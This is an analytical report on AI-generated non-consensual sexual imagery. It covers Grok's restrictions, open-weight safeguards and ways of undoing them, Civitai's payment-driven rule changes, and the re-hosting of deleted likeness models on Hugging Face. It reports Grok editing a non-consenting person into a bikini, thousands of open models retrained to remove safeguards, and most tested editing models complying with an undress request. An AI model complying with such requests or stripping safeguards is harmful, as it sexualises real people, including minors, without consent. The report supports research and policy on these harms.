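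Existing law may also cover more than Just Security suggests. The Digital Services Act regulates capability by requiring the largest platforms to assess risks arising from the design of their services. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X's three annual risk reports do not mention Grok. On her reading, the EU needed to enforce its existing law. The Commission's decision will show whether it agrees.

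For intimate images, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the objection that a model cannot know whether the person pictured has consented. X's rule of 14 January avoids this problem by prohibiting images that put any real person in revealing clothing. The rule also blocks people who want such a picture of themselves, but they seem to be few, since only 57 of the 1,526 requests in the Delft data were of that kind. Users sometimes tell the model that the person has not consented, as Reuters reporters did when they asked Grok to edit photographs. One asked for a friend's sister in a purple bikini, adding that she had not given permission, and Grok produced the picture.

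### How far use fell

Only Oh has figures from both before and after the first restriction. Her count of sexual images fell 78 percent, from about 6,700 an hour to roughly 1,500. The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash* reports this drop, but it is an unsigned summary and a weaker source than Bloomberg's report of the first count. The remaining sexual images still made up about 60 percent of Grok's public images, close to the share CCDH had found before. The paywall seems to have reduced the number of people making images without changing what they asked for.

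No one repeated the count after the second restriction. Fontana's team found 3 percent a month later, but that figure is not comparable because they counted conversations and required an explicit request about a real person. They decline to say whether abuse had risen or fallen. Even so, different definitions alone cannot easily explain a fall from 60 percent to 3, and the second restriction probably removed most of what remained after the paywall. It is unknown how many people moved to the Grok app or to a nudifier.

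The Delft data also suggest that xAI could easily have gone further by closing the nine accounts responsible for a fifth of the 1,526 confirmed cases. Only 839 users were behind all of the cases. By then X had said that only subscribers could get images from the Grok account, so it presumably had payment details for most of these users.

Under Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers, it matters whether a company has enough reason of its own to prevent the harm. On 6 January, while Grok was generating the images in large numbers, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. One of X's risk reports had classed the spread of CSAM on the platform as a "low risk item".

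## What control remains once a model's weights are public?

When Grok's pictures of undressed women caused an outcry, xAI could restrict the model overnight because it ran on the company's own servers. A company that has published its weights cannot do that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

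Nearly all of a developer's control comes before release, when it decides what the model will learn. Recent experiments suggest that a developer can make it much harder for others to put technical knowledge back into a language model. The evidence for image and video models is weaker. Early choices there seem to affect how many people misuse a model, but they do not stop determined users.

### Few developers, many users

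*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the supply chain behind sexual deepfake videos made without the subject's consent. Developers such as Alibaba and Stability AI publish models, and sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host them for download. Hobbyists then train specialised versions or adapters and upload them to the same sites, where others modify them again. Some people use these versions to build websites and apps, including nudifiers, and others run them on their own computers. Some of the output ends up on social networks and adult sites.

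Kamachee's team estimates that there are tens of developers and hosting sites, thousands of people who modify models, and millions of users. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a set of policy proposals, similarly describes a few developers, providers and sellers of computing power, and billions of potential users.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use them, and its only chance to refuse is before release. Developers are therefore a weaker chokepoint than one would expect from their small number. The thousands of people who modify models after release also matter more than their number suggests, because one of them can undo a developer's precautions and publish the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards.

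### From Stable Diffusion to Wan

People faked sexual pictures long before generative AI, but convincing fakes took skill and time. OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could make realistic pictures from a short description, in April 2022. It kept the weights on its own servers, filtered sexual material out of the training data, checked prompts and pictures, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers got past some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make fake nudes of particular people.

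Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. The company could not enforce the licence against people it could not see, and users can switch off any safeguard shipped with open weights. It had trained the model on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that contained a good deal of pornography and, as a researcher found in December 2023, CSAM.

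At first people mostly used the model to fake pictures of celebrities, whose photographs were already in its training data. Within months, new software let users train it to depict a private person from a few photographs. Hobbyists also released versions trained on sexual images, and interfaces that required no technical skill. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These totals are not counts of images, because the reports also cover grooming guides and nudifying apps.

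Adapters made this specialisation cheap. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found that 80 percent of models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai were LoRAs, a type of adapter. The paper attributes the rapid rise in deepfake models mainly to cheap, efficient retraining, and also to the better quality of Flux, a later family of open image models.

Kamachee's team then looked for the same pattern in video. In October 2025 they picked the ten most-downloaded families of open video models on Hugging Face, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month. They counted how often each family turned up in searches of three ordinary and three sexual Reddit forums, and on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. They then divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones, so a ratio above 1 means people use that family disproportionately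 for sexual material.

Wan 2.x, Alibaba's family of models, accounted for 40 percent of the sexual results on Reddit and 16 percent of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54. Its ratio was 1.50 among models on Civitai and the archive, and 1.04 among videos on Civitai. The last ratio is close to 1 mostly because people on Civitai use Wan for nearly everything. Kamachee and colleagues also call Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately sexual, but unlike Wan, each has a ratio below 1 on at least one measure. LTX-Video, for instance, scores 2.33 among models on Civitai and 0.04 on Reddit.

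All these figures describe sexual content in general. For legal and ethical reasons, the team did not search for non-consensual material. It assumed that the two are correlated.

### Filtering the training data

To limit misuse in ways that a user cannot simply switch off, a developer has four main options: filter the training data, train abilities out of the finished model, test how the model behaves after further training, and release it in stages.

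Filtering training data has worked best for technical knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The most strictly filtered model was trained on none of the flagged documents, which made up 8.4 percent of the main training data. A looser version used a classifier to recheck some of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

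The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology texts like those they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or word fragments), more than ten times longer than models whose safeguards the team had added after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, such as a paper from a search tool. None of the defences the team tried withstood an attack that combined such documents with further training.

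Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also urge caution about the headline number, because thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right texts may be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

Filtering has done much less for image models. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a measure that child-safety organisations recommend and that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow. It keeps pictures of children out of the training data of any model that also learns adult sexual content, and is meant to stop the model from combining the two. They used a harmless subject as a stand-in throughout.

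The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods missed 6 percent of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. Further training restored most of the ability that filtering had removed, and it could teach a model a subject absent from the original data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that such filters give hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. Filtering also made one model worse at drawing playgrounds.

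These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models had to learn different things. Casper and colleagues observe that filtering out a whole scientific field tends to have a lasting effect, while filtering out simpler tendencies such as toxic language does not. A model needs many documents to learn technical knowledge but probably only a few examples to learn what a new subject looks like, which is why hobbyists can make adapters at home.

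### Training abilities out

Developers can also try to remove an ability after a model has learned it, which researchers call unlearning. Inventors of unlearning methods often report that a model resists further training on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same methods, the best ones withstand only several hundred training steps.

Image models can even relearn erased subjects by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that a subject erased from a model, such as guns, could return after a user trained the model on something unrelated, such as photos of their own dog. They traced part of the problem to particular attention heads, small components of the network that hardly change during ordinary customisation. When an erasure method alters these heads, later training tends to pull them back toward their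 original state. Their own method changes other parts of the network instead, and the erasure lasted longer. The method is meant to withstand ordinary customisation, though, so it may do less against someone who deliberately trains the erased subject back in.

Suppressing an ability may work better while the model is still learning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of their training data and trained language models on the rest. After every 50 normal steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

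| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage grew with the size of the model, and general ability suffered little, though knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject, got somewhat worse. However, Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20 billion tokens for the largest, so an attacker could undo the suppression with only about a ten-thousandth of the original training text. The largest model is also less than a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and the advantage may not keep growing up to that size.

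It is hard to know how much any single test of tamper resistance proves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two of the Deep Ignorance models, one filtered and one not. The experimenters rescaled some of each model's weights without changing its answers, then gave the original and rescaled versions the same further training. Afterward, the rescaled filtered model was 8.7 percentage points more accurate on the biology questions than the original filtered model, while the rescaled unfiltered model was 17.3 points less accurate than its original. Rescaling neither adds nor removes knowledge, so a model's resistance to one attack depends partly on how its weights are scaled. A developer that runs only one attack could easily get a result that overstates its model's resistance.

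### Testing and releasing in stages

Few developers test an open model against even one attack that uses hostile further training. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the most capable open models, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported running such a test before release. Without it, a developer measures only how the model behaves as released, not how it behaves after malicious users retrain it.

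Staged release lets a developer see what people try with a model before publishing its weights. The developer can first offer the model to a small group, or host it and let customers retrain it on the company's servers, and then add safeguards or decide against publishing. Casper and colleagues also discuss partial release. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers so that nobody can run the rest without it, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Tying a model to approved hardware, or encrypting it so that only the developer can prepare inputs, is still impractical for large models. In all of these cases, the developer keeps control only because the weights are not fully public.

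### How little developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues checked what the developers of the ten video model families had published about these measures.

| Measure | Families covered | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material out of the training data | 2 of 10 | One sentence for Wan; a brief email about CogVideoX |
| Training abilities out, or making the model resist further training | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
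| Testing whether the model can produce sexual content | 2 of 10 | At least a paragraph for Cosmos; the same email for CogVideoX |
| Releasing in stages | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Banning non-consensual intimate images in the licence | 5 of 10 | From one sentence to two sections |

None of the developers reported testing a model after further training. For LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1, the team found no measures in any category. The most common measure, a clause in the licence, is also the least effective, because the developer cannot see who breaks it. The team wrote to all the developers and received one reply, about CogVideoX.

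A developer may take precautions without describing them, and the team read only English reports, although some of the companies work mainly in other languages. Disclosure also reveals little about whether precautions work. Alibaba is one of the two developers that mentioned filtering, yet people use its model more than any other to make sexual videos. Alibaba described its filtering in a single sentence that doesn't specify what was removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was too weak or hobbyists overcame a good one.

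### The Stable Diffusion comparison

The best evidence that filtering changes what people do comes from Stability AI, which filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 but not for the version before it. The company released version 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first release, and had used software to remove adult images from the data. For each version, Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified models on Civitai that hobbyists had built on it, and divided the number with a sexual tag by the number without one. The last column is calculated from their figures.

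| Version | Sexual models | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| 2.x, filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Hobbyists published 199 times as many sexual models for version 1.x as for 2.x. On its own, that figure makes filtering look extraordinarily effective. But they also published about 81 times as many models of every other kind, for landscapes, cartoon styles and so on. The gap is the product of two numbers:

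199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

The factor of 81 is the difference in general popularity. The factor of 2.45 is the drop in the ratio, from 0.49 to 0.20, and is the only part of the gap specific to sexual content. If version 2.x had been as popular as 1.x for everything else and had kept its own ratio, Civitai would have listed about 15,100 sexual models for it, a fall of nearly 60 percent instead of 99.5 percent.

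The filter may also have caused some of the unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual images. If many hobbyists left for that reason and stopped using it for other images, such as landscapes, then part of the 81 is due to the filter. But another user called the model "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", so it had other failings that would have put people off. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or the community's tastes may also have played a part. The filter's true effect lies somewhere between 2.45 and 199, and these counts cannot narrow the range further.

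SDXL is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Kamachee's team believes that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images after the complaints, but the company's report on SDXL does not say what was in the data. The team infers the change largely from the sexual models that followed, so those models cannot also be used as evidence of its effects.

The comparison shows that hobbyists chose not to repair a filtered model while an unfiltered one was available. The counts do not show that filtering reduced the total number of sexual images, because anyone disappointed with version 2.x could keep using 1.x.

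### Is the cat out of the bag?

One objection to developers taking precautions is what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.x and Wan 2.x are already on people's computers, and another company can always release an unfiltered model. On this view, a developer that takes precautions loses users to one that does not, and the harm continues.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce misuse even when a determined person can get past them. Their evidence comes from two studies of online piracy. In one, sales of legal copies rose 11 to 14 percent after search engines removed links to pirated ones. In the other, people moved to legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. Pirated films were still available, but many people did not keep looking for them. Kamachee and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger for fake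 nudes, since many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

Piracy is an imperfect parallel. Search engines can hinder people each time they look for a pirated film, but a person needs to find a model only once. People who can't find a pirated film can also buy a legal copy, and the studies measured those purchases. Nobody sells a lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate, so a teenager who can't find one tool must either give up or look for another, and the piracy figures do not show how many would do each.

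When a developer builds obstacles into a model's weights, one person can remove them for everyone by retraining the model and uploading the result. Other users then only have to download it. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* describes a large community of hobbyists around the free video models who write guides and share tools that make such videos easier to produce. The friction argument therefore holds only if few people retrain the models, as happened with version 2.x, or if hosting sites refuse the results. Laws against possessing a generator, where they exist, could also deter people.

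The objection is strongest for things open models already do well and weaker for new capabilities. Stable Diffusion 1.x made still pictures, so people who wanted video had to wait for new models, and a handful of developers again decided what those models would learn. Early choices can also last a long time. LAION-5B appeared in March 2022, and its makers published a cleaned version only in August 2024, after others had trained many models on the original. Some of those models are still in common use. Kamachee and colleagues use this history to show why developers should take care from the start. It supports their point, but it equally shows that later care cannot undo an early mistake.

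There are only tens of developers, so they could conceivably agree on basic precautions. Nearly all of them would have to agree, because users will move to whichever capable model has the fewest restrictions. Wan's lead in sexual video fits that prediction.

### How much generation is really local?

People can use an open-weight model without downloading it. According to MIT News, Stephen Casper, who co-wrote three of the studies above, told Wired that sexual deepfakes often come from apps built on open models. A user of such an app sends a photograph to a company's server, as a ChatGPT user does.

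Download counts do not show where a model runs. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b equal a quarter of one percent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, and they include repeated downloads by companies and automated systems. Few of the rest can be by home users, because the model's roughly 120 billion weights fill 60 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more than the memory of an ordinary graphics card. This comparison covers only one well-known model, and smaller text models do run on a good laptop. User surveys do not show how many people run models at home either. Ofcom's figure for British adults who use AI tools, for instance, counts them together with everyone who uses ChatGPT.

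By a rough estimate, local generation probably accounts for at most a few percent of all generated images. Civitai reported that people downloaded 600 million images and videos through its site in 2024, or about 1.6 million a day. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, or about 430 million a day. If home users make ten images for every one that passes through Civitai, which is a guess, they make 16 million a day, about 4 percent of OpenAI's total. Open models have probably gained users since 2024, which would raise the local share, but OpenAI is only one of several large providers, which would lower it.

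Open models do dominate sexual deepfakes, because the large providers mostly refuse to make them. xAI's Grok Imagine, a hosted generator that permits sexual video, made up 12.7 percent of the sexual results when Kamachee's team added it to their Reddit counts. But even here, much of the work happens on computers the users don't own. The research firm Graphika found that 34 services offering fake nudes drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Civitai's users trained 446,000 adapters through the site in 2024.

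Even dedicated makers of deepfakes often lacked powerful computers. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) analysed guides and discussions from what was then a leading forum for sexual deepfakes. The main difficulties were getting enough pictures of the victim's face, learning the software and finding a powerful computer. Members without one used the free tiers of cloud computing services. Better models have since reduced the need for pictures and skill, but video still takes much more computing than still images, which gives people a reason to rent computing power.

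The dark-web offenders who avoid hosted tools are probably the group most likely to run models at home. Nobody has counted their output, and an average over all users gives almost no information about them.

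## Have the sites that host models become the new moderators?

A site such as Civitai or Hugging Face has to decide whether to treat an uploaded model as content, to be judged the way a social network judges a photograph, or as a tool whose uses depend on whoever downloads it. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, argue that a model is both. It contains content, because it can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, and it is also a tool that people can use for things its uploader never planned.

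In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, uploaded to Hugging Face an open language model that he had retrained on posts from a 4chan board known for far-right hate. He had also let the model post on that board more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the model but at first offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors run it with one click. The company's staff eventually blocked it, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

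The sites have since written rules. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found that the policies of all seven large model-hosting sites they studied prohibit or restrict deepfakes of real people. Gorwa and Veale also found that neither platform law nor AI law clearly covered such sites, a gap that legislators have begun to close in Australia, for example (see *Which laws now reach the generator, and do they work?*). The sites' policies make them moderators, but in practice Civitai made its largest changes when companies it depended on threatened to stop serving it, and thousands of the models it deleted are still available elsewhere.

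### How Civitai's rules changed

Civitai opened in 2022 and had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. People upload models and adapters there, run them in the browser, and post the pictures they make. They pay for generation with a site currency called Buzz, which sold at 1,000 to the dollar.

Civitai always banned fake nudes of real people, but it allowed adapters that reproduced a particular person's face and adapters for particular sexual acts. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes how people downloaded one of each and combined them on their own or rented computers. Neither file broke a rule, so a moderator checking each file separately would have approved both.

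OctoML, which supplied Civitai with computing power, made an early push for stricter rules. 404 Media had reported on leaked chats that described some images made by Civitai's users as ones that "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML introduced a filter against sexually explicit images. Civitai blocked nude images of certain celebrities and began altering requests on mature themes to keep children out of the results. OctoML then dropped Civitai as a customer anyway, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

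Payment firms had more effect. Civitai (2025) told its users that in January 2025 its payment processors had demanded that it remove all sexual material or lose their service. On 23 April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped people earning money from it, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported at the time.

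Despite these concessions, Civitai lost card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and users could no longer buy Buzz by card or start a membership. That month Civitai also banned all models of real people, citing payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe.

Two more restrictions followed in July. According to Rawlins's *Civitai exits the UK*, a post on a forum for image-model users, Civitai blocked British users from 25 July, saying it lacked the resources to comply with Britain's new online safety rules on matters such as age checks. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, changed its terms to prohibit sexually explicit images from 31 July. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its own generator on 30 July.

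Stability AI can't check on people who run its models at home, but it could easily see whether Civitai was complying with the licence terms, because Civitai's generator was a public service. Civitai now passes such terms on to its users. In October 2026 it began marking models whose licences do not allow mature content, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Civitai's changelog.

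Civitai also split into two sites. In August 2025 it opened Civitai Green, a view of the site that hid sexual material, and in October it made Green a separate site that accepted cards. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that in April 2026 the original site became the clean one and all mature material moved to a new site, Civitai Red, largely because of pressure from payment processors. Civitai's release notes for November 2026 confirm that the two sites exist but do not date the split. The division is thin, since the notes show that both sites share the same files, downloads and reviews. A model can have a separate title, description and cover picture on each site, and Civitai checks the version on the clean site for mature content.

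404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that the rival site Tensor.Art also blamed payment processors when it announced in July 2025 that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities. With both sites restricting them, people who made such models were running out of easy places to host them.

### How a payment firm enforces its rules

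A website needs a contract with a payment processor to charge customers' cards. The processor passes each charge to the card networks and the customer's bank, then pays the website. It can make the contract conditional on what the website sells. If the website doesn't meet the conditions, the processor stops taking payments for it, and doesn't need a court order or have to examine any pictures to do so.

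According to Civitai's post, the January demand was to remove all sexual content, lawful or not, rather than to moderate it better. Civitai spent nine months looking for another processor, including among those that specialise in high-risk businesses, but found that these had strict requirements too. Meanwhile it sold Buzz through gift cards and experimented with cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September.

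Civitai then reorganised its currency so that card payments would not fund sexual images. Customers could buy Green Buzz by card but spend it only on Civitai Green. Yellow Buzz, which did not involve a mainstream card processor, paid for sexual images on the main site. Blue Buzz, which users earned through activity on the site, had previously worked for everything, but Civitai limited it to harmless images. Civitai said that its payment processors required this limit, that free credit had let people test harmful requests against its safety systems, and that clearer boundaries would help it build a sustainable business.

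This explanation comes from Civitai, which had a reason to blame someone else for its unpopular rules. But Tensor.Art gave the same explanation, and Civitai lost about half its buyers, a loss it is unlikely to have chosen.

Payment firms therefore have a great deal of power over a site that needs money, though they see almost none of what its users make. They can judge a line of business but can't tell a fake nude of a real woman from a drawing of an invented one. That helps to explain why the demand was so broad. It also explains why the money was separated but the sexual material wasn't removed, and Civitai Red still offers it.

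The April 2025 rules seem to have had little effect on what people uploaded to Civitai. Wang and colleagues counted the new models there whose uploaders advertised a use that at least one of the large hosting sites prohibits or restricts, and found 451 in April and 446 in May. One month is a short time to look for an effect, and the count includes models for uses that Civitai itself still allowed.

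### What people made and asked for on Civitai

Four studies measured the site in different ways before it banned models of real people. Wei and colleagues did the first large one, covering 87,000 models and 2 million images. According to the summary in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), they found that people who made abusive content often became more prominent on the site.

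Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records of more than 40 million images and 231,252 models from Civitai. The site gives every image a rating, from PG for all ages up to XXX. The share of images rated "not safe for work" rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. Civitai assigns these ratings mostly with automatic classifiers, which mistake pictures of women for explicit ones more often than pictures of men, so some of the images are probably milder than their ratings, but the increase is still large. The data cover only what people chose to post on Civitai, which may differ from what they generated and kept private.

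Civitai also flagged models that imitated a real person. Wagner and Cetinic found the flag on 33,804 adapters, about 15 percent of those on the site. *Deepfakes on Demand* identified nearly 35,000 such downloadable models from their descriptions, and 96 percent of them depicted women. People had downloaded all of these models almost 15 million times in total since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Download counts don't show how many images people made with the models or whether the images were sexual.

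Ghosh and colleagues studied demand instead. Civitai let users post a "bounty", a public request with a reward in Buzz for whoever fulfilled it best. The team saved the pages of all 4,847 requests still listed from October 2023 to January 2025. They classed a request as adult if any of its example pictures was rated R or higher, or if its text asked for adult material. For requests with milder pictures, they had a language model assign a theme, and a person then checked each apparent deepfake.

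Forty-eight percent of the requests were for adult material, and from September 2024 it made up more than half of each week's new requests. About 62 percent of all requests were for LoRAs, which anyone with the file can reuse.

Only 323 requests, or 7 percent, asked for a real person's likeness. Of those, 289 were for women, and 24 explicitly asked for adult material. The sums were small, about $6 for an average adult request and roughly $27,000 in total for all requests, although some people paid extra outside the system.

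Civitai had a safeguard for likeness requests, a notice that allowed only work-safe images and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. It appeared on 86 percent of the milder likeness requests but only 58 percent of the adult ones. The adult figure represents 14 of 24 requests, too few to establish how consistently Civitai applied the notice. More tellingly, Ghosh and colleagues found that requests for real people were still on the site when they wrote their paper, even though Civitai had banned them in August 2024.

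In three requests, the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics, and the man who had posted it replied that the pictures showed his wife. Civitai had no way to check, and if the woman existed and knew nothing about the request, neither did she. The problem remains because in November 2026 Civitai opened a new service through which users can hire one another to make custom LoRAs. It holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the work.

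### Where the deleted models went

When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, it gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Some users had already begun to organise on the chat service Discord. They downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, a much larger and more general site.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Wagner and Cetinic gave the reporter a list of the deleted models, and by July he had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. So about a tenth had reappeared on one other site within roughly two months.

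Both numbers are uncertain. Wagner and Cetinic had found about 34,000 flagged adapters in January 2025. Uploaders may have added another 16,000 models by May, or the 50,000 may include some that Civitai had not flagged. If the true total was nearer 34,000, about 15 percent reappeared. The 5,000 is almost certainly too low, so a tenth is a minimum. The reporter counted only copies he could trace on Hugging Face, and hundreds of people in the Discord channel were still finding and uploading more. Other archives exist, and nobody can count the copies on people's own computers.

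Wang's team ran the broadest study of how models spread. They searched eight hosting sites with 99 keywords drawn from the sites' own rules, such as "weapon" and "suicide", and used an AI model to pick out image generators whose descriptions advertised a prohibited or restricted use. They found 23,947 listings, dating from October 2022 to May 2026. Seventy-six percent were for sexual content and 38 percent for copyrighted characters; some were for both. The AI model's classifications matched those of human reviewers for 90 percent of a sample of 500 models. The search would miss any model whose description hides its purpose.

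The paper's main figure on spread, that 41 percent of these listings were copies from another site, overstates how common copying is among ordinary hosting sites. The team counted every copy as a separate listing, and 8,318 of the 9,760 copies were on a single archive site, which exists to collect models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of 15,629 listings were copies, or about 9 percent.

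This archive grew suddenly on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Of the listings that Wang's team found on the archive for that month, 79 percent had been copied from Civitai that day. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration and suggest that uploaders were choosing a more tolerant site, but it looks more like a backup, because uploaders kept publishing on Civitai at almost the same rate. A batch that arrives in one day is also more likely to come from a few people with automatic tools than from thousands of separate uploaders.

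In May 2026 the archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, which made up 12 percent of the harmful models on the archive. Wang's team did not know how many models Civitai had removed in total, so it could not calculate what share of them were still on the archive.

The deletions made likeness models harder to find. Wang's team found 935 listings for them across all eight sites in 2026, whereas Wagner and Cetinic had found almost 34,000 on Civitai alone. The methods are too different for an exact comparison, and a keyword search would miss the many copies on Hugging Face with uninformative names like "Test model". But those names also make the files hard for ordinary users to find. Someone who could once look up an actress on Civitai and see sample pictures now has to know where to go. Kamachee's team would expect many people to give up at that point, but no one has measured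 how many do.

People without a powerful computer can still use these models because other companies run them. Wang and colleagues found that two firms selling online access to image models offered 3,930 of the models the researchers had collected. More than a third of these came from the archive.

Exact copies should be easy for Hugging Face to catch. Civitai already computes a hash of every model on its site, and in October 2026 it began refusing uploads that copy another creator's model. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosting sites share the hashes of the models they remove. Any change to a file defeats these ordinary hashes, so sharing them would stop little besides careless copying, but much of the copying seems to be careless. The copies are also concentrated in a small number of accounts. When the team followed the archive's links to Hugging Face, they found 3,820 files from only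 424 accounts.

Hugging Face has acted mostly in response to complaints. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without the explicit consent of the person shown, but 404 Media found no rule against models of real people as such, and the company did not answer the publication's questions. In July 2025 the publication Transformer asked about tools for making sexual deepfakes of teenage celebrities. Hugging Face then removed some, but not all, of the models it had been told about, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Many of the re-uploaded files have no description, which gives the users Hugging Face relies on to report violations little information to identify them.

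Payment firms also have less leverage over Hugging Face than over Civitai. Sexual material was a large part of Civitai's business. Hugging Face has investors such as Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and most of its work is unrelated to sex, so a processor would have to cut off a major software company over a tiny share of its files.

### Image editors on Hugging Face

By 2026, an abuser no longer needed an adapter to depict a particular person. With a one-sentence instruction, an image-editing model can alter the person in a single photograph, so deleting likeness adapters protects celebrities more than it protects a former colleague or classmate.

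Hugging Face offers models through Spaces, small apps that anyone can run free in a browser. Outside developers write the apps, but Hugging Face runs them, which puts it in much the same position as a model provider. With a model that users download, the company can only decide whether to offer the file.

AI Forensics, the Paris non-profit that also examined Grok's images, investigated these apps in the summer of 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) carried out three tests for its report, *Unmoderated by Design*.

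The researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generation and had a language model read the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Three percent had code to check the output for forbidden material, and none had code to check the user's request or uploaded picture.

This test could miss safeguards outside the app's own code, such as a model's own refusal of certain requests, so Bouchaud and Semenzin ran a second test. They took the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and asked each one, in the same six plain words, to undress a woman in a picture, which they had generated with AI to avoid harming anyone. Seven complied, which shows that users would not need any tricks. The test involved only one request and one picture, so it doesn't show how well the models would do this to real photographs.

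In the third test, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces never generated anything and gave every user an error message. After a week, the researchers had 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the requests into types, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

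| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

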